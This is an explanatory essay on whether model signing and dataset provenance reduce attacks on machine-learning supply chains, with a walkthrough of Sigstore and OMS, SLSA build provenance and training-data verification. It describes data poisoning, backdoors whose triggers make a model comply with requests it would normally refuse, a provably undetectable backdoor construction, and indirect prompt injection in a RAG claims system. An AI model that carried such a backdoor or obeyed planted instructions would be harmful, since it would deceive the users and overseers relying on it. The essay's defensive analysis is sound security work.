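# Do model signing and dataset provenance tracking reduce adversarial machine-learning risk?

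## The attacks, the two controls and the dispute

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A model learns its behaviour from examples, stores it in numbers called weights, and applies it to each input it receives. Anyone who can change the examples, the weights or the input can change what the model does, often without changing the software around it.

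Two of the proposed defences come from ordinary software security. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's files, so that a user can check who released them and whether they have changed since. Dataset provenance tracking records where training data came from and what people did to it afterwards. Both are controls on artefacts, the files that a machine-learning system loads or is built from, such as weights, datasets and configuration files. Advocates expect them to keep attackers out between data collection and deployment. Sceptics reply that much of what reaches a working model comes from people who do not sign what they supply.

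### One model, from raw data to an answer

Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and publishes it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and republish. A volunteer shrinks it to run on cheaper machines. An insurance company installs the volunteer's version, and its staff use it to answer questions from a library of claims documents. Such chains are ordinary. Separate organisations often handle the data collection, training, deployment and application-building behind one generative system, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

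The laboratory starts by collecting text, most of it from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model of 520 billion parameters efficiently takes about 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Usually no single organisation controls all of that text. A published dataset may be only a list of links to other people's servers, and an attacker who buys one of the linked domains can swap the page before the laboratory downloads it. Anyone who can change such a page can attempt data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Later rounds of training may use example answers and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom can attempt the same thing.

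Some poisoning makes a model worse in general or wrong on one chosen question. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input, so tests that don't include the trigger miss it. The attacker must plant the backdoor and later supply the trigger, which might be an odd phrase that makes the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the training code or the weights. During training, the laboratory's engineers, the suppliers of its software libraries and any intruder in its systems could alter the code or weights. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that an insider could tamper with a finished model before it is published.

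Next the laboratory uploads the model to a model hub, a public site where people post and fetch models and datasets. Hugging Face, the dominant hub, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). A dishonest hub operator, an intruder in the hub's systems, or a thief with the laboratory's password can then replace the model file with another. Some formats for saved models also allow embedded code, which runs on the user's machine when the model loads. An attacker who puts malicious code in a model file is carrying out a conventional software attack and need not know any machine learning.

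The volunteer then downloads the weights and quantizes them, storing each number at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller hardware. The result is usually a GGUF file, a format for models run locally that packs the weights together with metadata and a chat template (the script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads). *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) lists the conversion's inputs besides the original weights: a recipe setting the precision of each part, calibration statistics from running the model over sample text, the software environment, and non-weight parts such as the template. The volunteer usually supplies most of these and can alter any of them. At the insurance company, an engineer copies the finished file to a server, where anyone with write access to the storage can also alter it.

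The attacks so far change an artefact before the model runs. Outsiders can also attack a model while it is answering questions, without access to its files. The insurer's system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. Claimants and garages wrote many of those documents. One document could contain an instruction to describe the claim as already approved. Planting instructions in content that a model will read, so that it acts on them, is called indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and they note that the victim is often the person who asked the question.

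In evasion, which also happens at this stage, the attacker crafts an input to fool a finished model. For example, small changes to a picture of a stop sign can make a vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign. In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to recover information about the model's weights or build a working copy. Nobody needs to extract an open-weight model, but a company that has privately fine-tuned one may worry about extraction. Neither attack changes the publisher's files, so checking files cannot stop them, and neither advocates nor sceptics of signing seriously dispute this.

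### Hash, signature, provenance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and even the slightest change gives a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest as a given file, so the digest can stand in for the file.

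A digital signature ties a digest to a signer. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature over the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot use that key to produce a new one. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, an open-source signing system, hashes the content first and then signs the digest. A model consists of several files, so CoSAI recommends one signature over a manifest that lists all the files with their hashes.

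Suppose the laboratory's folder holds weights, a configuration file and a chat template, and the laboratory signs a manifest with a hash of each. If an intruder at the hub changes one number in the weights, the insurer's engineer will recompute the hashes and find that one no longer matches. The intruder could write a new manifest for the altered weights, but he couldn't sign it as the laboratory. He could produce a valid signature of his own, so the engineer has to decide beforehand whose signature to accept. Now suppose instead that a poisoned web page entered the training data months earlier and gave the model a backdoor. All three hashes would match and the signature would be valid, because the backdoor was already in the model when the laboratory signed and released it.

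Provenance covers that earlier period. RAND's *Data Provenance* uses IBM's definition, a historical record of where data originated and of the processes and transformations it went through. An entry in the laboratory's record might list which web crawl the text came from, which script removed duplicates, and which version of the model the team trained on the remainder. Lineage is the part of this record that links an artefact to those it derives from. An entry that the laboratory has signed is called an attestation. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has edited it, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI acknowledges this and relies on reputation, since a consumer who catches a signer in a false claim can stop trusting that signer.

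### The case that the controls close the route

Advocates start from the premise that models are hard to inspect. Weights are not readable the way source code is, and Google (2023) argued that examining a model cannot establish whether someone has injected bad behaviour into it. If inspection fails, the buyer has to know how the model was made. Software engineers have faced this problem for years with compiled programs, and Google proposed applying their solution to models. In this approach, training is a kind of build and training data a kind of dependency, so signatures can protect the finished model while SLSA, a framework of graded requirements for software builds and their records, covers the process that produced it.

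On this view, the controls mainly protect models and datasets as they pass from one party to another. When Google announced a stable version of a model-signing library in April 2025, it claimed that signing models during training and verifying them before every use could prevent most of the compromises on its map of the supply chain, provided the training infrastructure is trustworthy. CoSAI makes the strongest claim about distributors. It says that with signatures in place, the risk that a malicious or hacked hub alters a model is "completely eliminated", so users no longer have to trust the hub.

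Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* addresses insider attacks with a transparency log, a public append-only record of signatures. A rogue employee who signs a bad model in the company's name leaves an entry that the company can find. CoSAI argues that an attacker who wants to stay hidden must also compromise several parties at once, such as the system that builds the model and the one that issues signing credentials. Lineage records make problems quicker to trace when something goes wrong. In Google's 2023 example, good records let users quickly identify which models need retraining because of a flaw in a training framework.

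In principle, this argument can also hold for open weights. Each party that fine-tunes or converts a model can sign the result and extend the lineage, and a company can refuse to run any model that lacks an acceptable chain. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want publishers of open models to prove properties of their datasets as well as sign the models. The manifest can also include chat templates. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), which describes an attack through templates and metadata, concedes that signing the entire release bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack "by construction".

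### The case that too much comes in unsigned

Sceptics can accept the cryptography and still object that signing covers too little. In the example, the first gap is the volunteer's conversion, because the laboratory signed the full-precision weights but the insurer runs the converted file. Liu and Tsai consider having the volunteer sign that file and find this insufficient. The signature proves that the file came from the volunteer, but a dishonest volunteer can validly sign a backdoored conversion. To link the converted file to the original, somebody has to redo the conversion and compare digests. Even an exact match would not help if the original weights were malicious.

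Open models change after release in other ways besides conversion. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists fine-tuning, adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour) and systems that combine models, adapters and prompt templates while running. Each combination is in effect a new artefact, and more parties would have to sign as these accumulate. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports from earlier work that the links between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. The advocates' unbroken chain of signed lineage is possible, but for many models nobody has recorded the links.

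Practice also lags behind what the tools allow. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* observes that people on open hubs treat templates and configuration files as code to edit freely and rarely sign the whole bundle. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue using OMS, a common format for model signatures, but that enforcement is still manual when a server downloads a model.

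Retrieval is a harder problem for the advocates, because better habits would not solve it. A claimant's letter has no signer whom the insurer has chosen to trust. Even if the claimant signed it, the signature would only prove who wrote it, which the insurer already knows. The danger is what the model does with the text. Provenance records have the same limit for web pages in the training data. A page can be poisoned even if a complete record shows that it came from a given address on a given day.

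RAND treats provenance safeguards as useful for retrieval systems too, where trust filters and content scoring can restrict the model to vetted documents. That seems right for a closed library of company manuals. But a system that searches the open web or reads incoming mail has to accept text from strangers to do its job, and even a vetted source can pass on text that a stranger wrote.

The disagreement is narrower than the slogans make it sound. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee robustness, and Liu and Tsai's remedy for the conversion gap still relies on signing, since it combines a better signed manifest with recomputation. The remaining dispute is mostly over how much of the total risk comes through altered files, how far signed lineage can follow a model through its derivatives, and how often anyone will verify it.

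### What "meaningfully reduce" means

Vassilev and colleagues adopt a definition of risk that combines how much an event threatens a system with how severe the outcome would be if the event occurred. A control can therefore reduce risk in three ways. It can block an attack, as when the engineer's check rejects the altered weights. It can make an attack harder, as when the intruder has to steal the laboratory's signing credentials as well as break into the hub. It can also help people find and undo the damage sooner, as when they use lineage records to trace a poisoned dataset to the models it went into. Any of these counts as a meaningful reduction if attackers would plausibly use the route it affects.

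An attacker blocked at the model hub may instead poison a web page or plant an instruction. If that attack is just as easy and does the same harm, overall risk barely falls. Added difficulty reduces risk when an attack demands more resources or effort than attackers have or are willing to commit. This applies to signing as it does to testing models before deployment, which Vassilev and colleagues say cannot rule out every attack but can make attacks harder than an attacker will accept.

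Analyzing how a control works can show, almost as certainly as a proof, that it blocks an attack if the keys stay secret, the manifest covers the relevant file, and the user checks. It cannot show how often these conditions hold. That requires measurements of model hubs, which count signed models or converted files that an outsider can trace to their source. These counts give an upper limit on the share of downloads that a control can protect today. But they don't record attacks, so they cannot establish that any attack became harder to carry out or was detected sooner.

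In controlled experiments, researchers choose the attack, the model and the defence. These experiments can test whether tampering gets past a check and roughly how many poisoned documents or how much computing time it takes. They are poor at measuring how quickly an attack would be discovered, because the researchers know about it from the start. Incident reports are better for this because they can give real dates for the break-in and the clean-up. But blocked attacks seldom produce a report and undiscovered ones never do, so the number of reported incidents is a poor measure of how much a control prevents.

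The effort and money that real attackers must spend, and the total risk across all routes, are the hardest things to observe, so the evidence on them is largely expert judgement. Practitioners can weigh factors that no dataset captures, but some of the strongest statements in favour of signing come from organisations that build the tools, including Google and the Sigstore project. Others can independently check these organisations' account of how signing works, but their estimates of how much risk it removes deserve more caution.

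## How model signing works and what a valid signature proves

Anyone can check how the signing tools work by running them on a folder of files and seeing what they accept and reject. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents OMS as a standard for models of any format and size. The reference tool is a free Python package, documented in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

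### From a folder to a signature

A toy model makes the steps easy to follow. Its folder holds three files, each containing a single word. A real weights file would contain billions of numbers, but the procedure is the same. The tool hashes each file and lists the results in a manifest:

| File | Contents | SHA-256 digest begins |
|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | hello | 2cf24dba |
| config.json | world | 486ea462 |
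| chat_template.txt | test | 9f86d081 |

The tool then puts the list into a fixed order and layout, because a signature covers exact bytes and reordering the list would require a new one. CoSAI suggests also computing a single root digest for the whole model that other documents can cite. The tool can hash portions of very large files in parallel.

Signing the whole list of files once is safer than signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that people can combine individually signed files in ways the developer never intended. For example, an attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's template, and every file would still have a valid signature.

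The manifest goes into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, which ties each file name to its digest. An envelope holds the statement and the signature, and a Sigstore bundle contains the envelope and whatever a user needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The bundle is one small file, normally called model.sig, that accompanies the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, so model file formats don't need to support it.

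A company can sign models with a long-lived private key, which it can keep on a hardware device, and publish the matching public key. But anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the company's name until somebody notices the theft.

Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. When an engineer runs the sign command, the tool asks her to log in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. It then makes a new key pair and sends the public key, with proof of the login, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the proof and issues a certificate tying that key to her account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the tool then discards the private key, so a thief who later searches her laptop won't find it. An automated job can also sign under its own identity, such as a particular GitHub workflow, without anyone logging in.

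The tool also records the signature and certificate in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor builds a Merkle tree by hashing its entries, hashing those digests in pairs, and repeating until one root digest remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the user's tool recomputes the path to the root. The proof's length grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a proof for a log of a billion entries needs only about 30 digests. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had kept an earlier root could prove that the operator had rewritten the log.

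The log entry also includes a timestamp, which shows that the model was signed while the certificate was valid, even though the certificate has expired by the time most users download the model. The log exposes a rogue signature only if someone checks it, so Sigstore tells signers to monitor the log for entries under their own identity.

### Checking the signature

To verify a model, the user runs a command on its folder and supplies the signature file, the signer's expected identity and the provider that confirms that identity. IBM's instructions for its Granite models, for example, name one IBM address as the signer. The library has a default signing method, but users must configure verification themselves because, according to the documentation, "there are no sensible defaults".

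Suppose the signed manifest pairs each file path pᵢ with a digest hᵢ, and fᵢ is the file now at that path. With Sigstore, the check succeeds only if all of the following hold:

- the signature over the manifest is valid;
- the certificate comes from Fulcio and names the expected identity and provider;
- the log entry is genuine;
- H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file, where H is the hash function;
- the folder contains no file that the manifest lacks.

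A successful check shows that someone able to sign as that identity signed exactly these files. CoSAI calls this an integrity claim and distinguishes it from claims about how the model was made or how well it scores on a test.

CoSAI recommends that users compare the signer's identity with a deployment policy before they check the files. The policy can include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on pickle, a saved-model format that can carry executable code. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking signatures when a publisher uploads a model, when a company picks it for an application, and when someone uses it to build another model.

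All this depends on the tool working. Version 1.0 of the command-line program had a bug that made it report success even when verification failed, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. An automated deployment that relied on the program's result would have accepted an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

### Four attacks on three files

Suppose the laboratory signs the toy model and uploads it, and the insurer's engineer later downloads and checks it.

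If an intruder at the hub changes one byte of the weights file, its digest no longer matches the manifest and the check fails. Deleting a file has the same effect. When Red Hat signed a copy of a Granite model and then removed its configuration file, the tool reported a signature mismatch. Because the hash covers every byte, the check catches all the kinds of tampering Google lists, including altered weights, backdoors built into a model's architecture and malicious code in the saved file, if they happen after signing. The insurer needs a rule that a failed check stops the deployment. The rule must treat a missing signature as a failure, because otherwise the intruder can avoid the check by deleting model.sig.

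An attacker could instead replace all three files, write a new manifest and sign it from his own account. The hashes would match, the certificate would be genuine and the log would contain the entry. The check would fail only because the engineer specified the laboratory's identity and the certificate is for a different one. She needs to get the correct identity from a source the attacker can't edit. If she copies it from the model's page on the hub, an attacker who controls that page can put his own identity there. With long-lived keys, the equivalent mistake is trusting whatever public key comes in the bundle.

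In a third case, the laboratory leaves the chat template out of the manifest, perhaps because it expects to edit the template often. An attacker then alters the template on the hub. By default, the tool rejects a folder that contains any file not listed in the manifest. But users have ordinary reasons to relax this rule, since hubs and version-control systems add their own files. IBM's command, for example, skips two such paths. Version 1.1.0 of the package added an option to ignore all unlisted files. According to Sigstore, the same release also records which files the signer skipped and can skip them automatically at verification. With either setting, the folder could pass verification despite the altered template. The insurer's policy should therefore reject unlisted files, or at least prevent the application from loading them. CoSAI suggests that hubs could reject them too.

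In the worst case, an attacker takes over the laboratory's signing account, as attackers have done to other software publishers, and signs a backdoored model with the laboratory's real identity. Every step of the check then succeeds. The laboratory may discover the forged release in the log, but only after the signing and only if somebody is monitoring the log. An attacker who steals a long-lived key can avoid leaving even that trace by signing without using the log.

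The insurer can make this attack harder by requiring a second signature from an independent reviewer, or by accepting only signatures made by a particular build workflow instead of a person's account. It can also pin the digest of a release it has already tested and refuse any other release until it has tested that one too. Pinning also stops a simpler attack, in which someone at the hub restores an old release that the laboratory signed before fixing a fault. An ordinary check would accept the old release because its signature is still valid.

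### Signing a record of the build

An attacker inside the training system doesn't need the signing account, because he can alter the model before the laboratory signs it. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders changed the program during the build, and the company then signed it through its normal process, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys.

SLSA covers the build stage with build provenance, a signed statement about how a build ran. For a model, the statement might record which platform ran the training script, the script's version, its inputs, and the digest of the resulting weights. SLSA's levels differ mainly in how hard this statement is to forge. Level 0 requires nothing, and Level 1 requires an attestation of how the build ran. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates a signed attestation, which gives weak protection against tampering. Level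 3 requires a hardened service and gives strong protection.

SLSA's *Build* sets two main requirements for a Level 3 platform. First, the platform must prevent one run from influencing another, even within the same project. A malicious test job, for example, must not be able to leave altered files on a shared disk for the real training job to pick up. Second, the platform must keep the secret that signs provenance away from any step the user defines. If the training script could read that secret, anyone who altered the script could sign a false account of the build. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, turns these requirements into a practical test. At Level 3, an attacker who fully controls a build job should not be able to produce a trusted attestation.

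An attacker can still make the build job produce a bad model, but the provenance will show which workflow and settings started the job, and a user can compare these with what the laboratory said it would run. SLSA lists insiders, stolen credentials and other customers of the same build service among the threats that Level 3 blocks during a build. It does not cover the quality of the inputs, so a model built from poisoned data can still have a reliable Level 3 provenance record.

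The Sigstore project includes a separate tool that generates SLSA provenance for models built on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud. According to SLSA, Level 3 usually requires significant changes to existing build platforms. Those changes are probably harder to make for a training run that occupies a cluster for weeks, with engineers restarting it and adjusting settings, than for a conversion job that finishes in an hour. The volunteer's quantization in the running example would be a good candidate for Level 3.

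A user who checks only model.sig learns nothing about how the model was built. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, the developer ralphbean lists the model signature, the SLSA provenance and the inventory of components as separate attestations. To benefit from both the signature and the provenance, a company needs a policy that requires both and confirms that they refer to the same files.

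### The cost of hashing large models

In *Sentry*'s tests, signing a payload with a single model digest on a graphics processor (GPU) took only about 9 milliseconds. Hashing is the slow step, because the computer has to read every byte of the model each time somebody checks it.

The largest model in those tests, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 gigabytes. Hashing it on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, compared with 34 seconds to save it to disk. Moving the work to a GPU made SHA-3 hashing up to 269 times faster. The gain for SHA-256 was between 1.1 and 30 times on the main test machine, because ordinary processors have special instructions for that function. The processor baseline hashed the whole model in sequence, so a tool that hashes portions in parallel, as the OMS package can, should reduce the GPU's advantage.

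GPT2-XL is small by current standards. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* estimates, without benchmark results, that SHA-256 hashing on an ordinary processor takes "several minutes" for a 100-gigabyte model and tens of minutes for one near a terabyte. Extending *Sentry*'s slowest rate gives similar figures of about 5 minutes for 100 gigabytes and 50 minutes for a terabyte. But the GPU paper also estimates 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models averaging 50 gigabytes each, which is 18 to 36 seconds per model, or about a minute per 100 gigabytes. Hashing time probably depends heavily on the machine and the software, and the published figures are accurate only to within a factor of several.

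A few minutes of checking matters little to a company that installs a new model once a month, but it is a real burden for a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises. Such a service may check the model once and then rely on the saved result, which gives an attacker with access to its storage time to change the files after the check. *Sentry* narrows this gap by hashing the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. Configuration files and chat templates are not part of the weights, so they still need an ordinary file check.

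Datasets are slow to check for the same reason. In *Sentry*'s tests with small batches on an ordinary processor, authentication took 41 per cent of the time needed to prepare a set of images for training and 76 per cent for a set of texts. On a GPU, the shares fell to 13 per cent for images and 5 per cent for texts.

### What a check does to each attack

The table assumes that the insurer checks the laboratory's signature when it downloads the model, using working software.

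| Attack | Effect of the signature check | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Altering weights, settings or embedded code after signing | Blocks it | The manifest must cover the file, and a missing signature must count as a failure |
| Substituting a model signed by a stranger | Blocks it | The user must know the right identity from an independent source |
| Altering a file outside the manifest | Blocks it only if the tool rejects unlisted files | The application can refuse to load unlisted files |
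| Putting back an older signed release | Lets it through | Pinning the digest blocks it |
| Altering files between the check and loading | Lets it through | A check at loading narrows the gap |
| Signing with a stolen account or key | Lets it through | A second signer makes it harder; a monitored log may expose it |
| Altering the training code or weights before signing | Lets it through | Level 3 provenance makes tampering during the build harder |
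| Poisoning the training data | Lets it through | Dataset provenance may help trace it |
| Planting a backdoor in a quantized copy | Cannot check the copy, because the original digests no longer apply | Somebody must verify the conversion |
| Evasion | None | The attacker changes the input, not the model |
| Model extraction | None | The attacker only sends queries |
| Indirect prompt injection | None | The attacker changes a document that the model reads |

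The attacks that signing blocks all happen while the model is on its way from the laboratory to the insurer. Protection against them is very strong, because an attacker without a key would have to break the hash function or forge a signature. The last three attacks work even when the model is authentic.

Sharif also points out, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, that signing model files does not cover the answers a model produces. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives its files and cannot check them, so the operator could sign one model and run a cheaper one.

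### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

If a backdoor is already in the model when the laboratory signs it, a buyer may be unable to find it by testing the model or studying its weights. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved this for some models, provided that certain widely believed assumptions in cryptography hold.

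They consider a customer who pays a service to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. An honest service returns a model h. A dishonest one returns a backdoored model h̃ and keeps a secret key, with which it can make a slight change to any input and so change the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every test D that runs in a feasible time satisfies

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h̃) = 1]| ≤ negl(n).

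Here D outputs 1 when it classifies a model as backdoored, n is a security parameter that sets the strength of the cryptography, and negl(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. This means no feasible test can tell the two models apart much better than by guessing.

Their most general result concerns a tester who can send inputs and see the outputs but not the weights. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. All secure digital signatures, including those on models, depend on the same assumption. The dishonest service adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each input as a signature on the rest. When the signature is valid, the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, as with practically every input a tester would try, it classifies normally. To find an input on which the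 original and backdoored classifiers differ, the tester would have to forge a signature. This works for any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature, but somebody who could read the weights might notice the extra component.

A stronger result holds even when the tester can see all the weights and the training data, but it covers only simple models. One such model uses random Fourier features. The training program draws random vectors gᵢ and offsets bᵢ, computes cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) for each input x, and learns a weighted sum of the results. The sign of the sum decides the category. A dishonest service draws the vectors so that, for some secret vector ω, each product ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding ω to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which changes the sign of each term and therefore the category.

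To detect this, a tester would have to tell the doctored vectors from ordinary random ones. That means solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible because they have linked it to long-studied lattice problems. The same four researchers gave a similar construction for a neural network with one hidden layer. It relies on the assumed difficulty of another statistical problem, sparse principal component analysis.

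If the assumptions hold, no practical inspection method can work for every model, so a clean inspection cannot prove that a model is safe. Inspection may still catch some backdoors, because attackers can be careless and the result for testers who can read the weights does not extend to large language models. Other defences might disable a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding noise to inputs.

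The theorem both weakens and strengthens the case for signing. The laboratory can unknowingly sign a model that a training contractor has backdoored, and neither the laboratory nor its customers may be able to find the backdoor. But the theorem also strengthens the advocates' premise that models are hard to inspect, which makes it more important to know who could have tampered with them. If a file is unsigned, the suspects include everyone who handled it on the way to the insurer. A valid signature narrows them to the laboratory, its suppliers, and anyone who could get into its training system or signing account.

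The random-features attack also shows how detailed a build record must be to be useful. The service can use the agreed data and the agreed method for fitting the weights, and cheat only when it draws the random vectors, so a record of the data and general method would not reveal the cheating. If the record also identified the exact code and random seed, an auditor could repeat the draw and compare the vectors without finding the hidden pattern in the finished weights.

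## How dataset provenance is recorded and what the record can prove

An auditor needs the data, the code and the random seed to repeat a training run. People use "provenance" for three different claims a laboratory can make about that data. The laboratory can publish a hash, which commits it to the dataset's exact contents. It can publish a history of where each part of the data came from and what its engineers did to it. Or it can try to prove that a particular model was trained on that dataset and nothing else.

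A laboratory could publish the correct hash of a dataset it never used, or an accurate history of a dataset it later altered. A buyer worried about data poisoning therefore needs to know whether the supplier is claiming to identify a dataset, to describe its history, or to have trained the model on it.

### Fixing the contents

For a small public dataset, one hash of the whole file is enough. But an auditor needs the entire file to check that hash, which is awkward if the file is huge or confidential. With a Merkle tree, the structure Rekor uses for its log, an auditor can check part of the dataset without having the rest.

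Suppose the dataset consists of four web pages, d₁ to d₄. The laboratory computes hᵢ = H(dᵢ) for each page and then

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ∘ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ∘ h₄), root = H(h₁₂ ∘ h₃₄),

where H is the hash function and ∘ means joining two digests end to end. The laboratory signs and publishes only the root. If an auditor later asks about the third page, the laboratory gives her d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. She hashes d₃, combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with that, and compares the answer with the published root. A match shows that d₃ was in the dataset, and she hasn't had to read the other three pages.

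Proving that a page was absent is harder. The auditor must either see every digest in the bottom row or have proof that the laboratory sorted them. If they are sorted, two adjacent digests can prove that the page's digest is missing, because it would have to appear between them. Even then, the proof covers only one exact version of the page. If the attacker's page entered the dataset with an extra space, its digest would be different and the search would miss it.

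A Merkle tree can also cover facts about the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, proposes a commitment that includes sources, licences, preprocessing steps and limits on how much each source contributes. The root would expose any later change to those entries, but it would not prove that whoever wrote them recorded the facts correctly.

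### Recording the history

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, an early design for signed dataset histories. The three Microsoft researchers adapted it from a system for authenticating images, video and audio. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest containing an identifier, a description and one or more hashes. Many training datasets are text files with no standard place for a signature, so the manifest for training.csv can be stored beside it as training.csv.man. For a large dataset, the creator can hash successive chunks, which lets the training program check the data as it arrives.

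VAMP records lineage with back-pointers. A fine-tuned model's manifest points to the manifest of the model it started from, and can also point to the manifests of its training and validation data. An investigator can follow these pointers from a model back to the original datasets, provided that everyone along the way wrote a manifest. VAMP also enters manifests in a ledger that preserves the order of publication, so a signer cannot backdate a manifest by changing their computer's clock.

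In their design, Stokes and colleagues assume that the VAMP service, its database, the software tools, the ledger, the certificate authorities and every computer's operating system are secure. They contrast these components with training data, which people copy widely and seldom protect with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Attackers can now make two different files with the same MD5 hash.

C2PA, a standard for recording the origin and editing of media, takes a similar approach. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* calls the signed record a Content Credential and an artefact's inputs its ingredients. A fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. A dataset made of many files gets a top-level credential that lists each file's address and hash, and separate credentials can cover the parts used for training, testing and evaluation.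 The guidance also suggests credentials for intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) so that users can trace later versions of a model to a common ancestor.

The same guidance warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order in which it sees the data. A list of file hashes would not reveal this, because every file would still match its hash.

A bill of materials is a simpler record, an inventory of a product's components. For an AI system, it lists software dependencies and information about the model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, now have fields for models and datasets. These inventories help a company find which of its products contain a bad component, but their accuracy depends on what the supplier reports. C2PA recommends signing SPDX 2.3 files because they are unsigned, so an attacker who can edit one can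 also change the checksums it lists.

Many engineers log training runs with tools such as Weights & Biases. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) observe in *Atlas*, a design from Intel Labs, that such logs are typically unauthenticated. Even a signed log would not stop a laboratory from listing one dataset and secretly training on another as well.

### Checking a training run from its transcript

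Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to detect that kind of cheating. In their protocol, a verifier such as a regulator receives a transcript containing the training data, code, settings and checkpoints, and must decide whether that data produced the final weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, and small differences in hardware behaviour would prevent an exact match.

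The protocol starts by limiting the trainer's choices. The trainer must calculate the random seed s from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here d₁ to dₐ are the records and r is a random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one record produces an unrelated order, so a dishonest trainer cannot easily finish a run and then find an innocent dataset that fits it. If the laboratory built the seed with a Merkle tree, it could show the verifier only the records she needs.

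The verifier then looks for signs of recent learning. A model's loss is a measure of its prediction error, and it tends to be unusually low on text that the model has just seen. For a record d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d.

On average, the score should peak at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on that part of the data. If the trainer invented the checkpoints, the peak will be missing. The verifier also looks for abnormally large weight changes between checkpoints, and can retrain suspicious segments and compare the results.

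With a 1 per cent sample of the data, the seed and memorization checks used about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting any retraining. Choi and colleagues ran their main experiments on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and tested memorization on models with up to 1 billion parameters. The checks detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained made-up checkpoints. They also distinguished honest segments from ones in which the trainer had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the data.

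Undisclosed extra data is more relevant to poisoning, and the protocol is weaker against it. The memorization test cannot find undisclosed records because the verifier doesn't have them to test. In one experiment, the attacker added roughly 25 million tokens of GitHub code, equal to 5 per cent of a single segment of about 490 million tokens. The weights changed by a suspicious amount, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also misses backdoors made by slightly editing the weights.

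Retraining random segments is most likely to catch cheating when it is widespread. If nine of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments contained secret data, retraining two at random would include at least one of the nine with probability 1 − (9 × 8)/(18 × 17), or about 76 per cent. If only one segment did, the chance would fall to 2 in 18, or 11 per cent.

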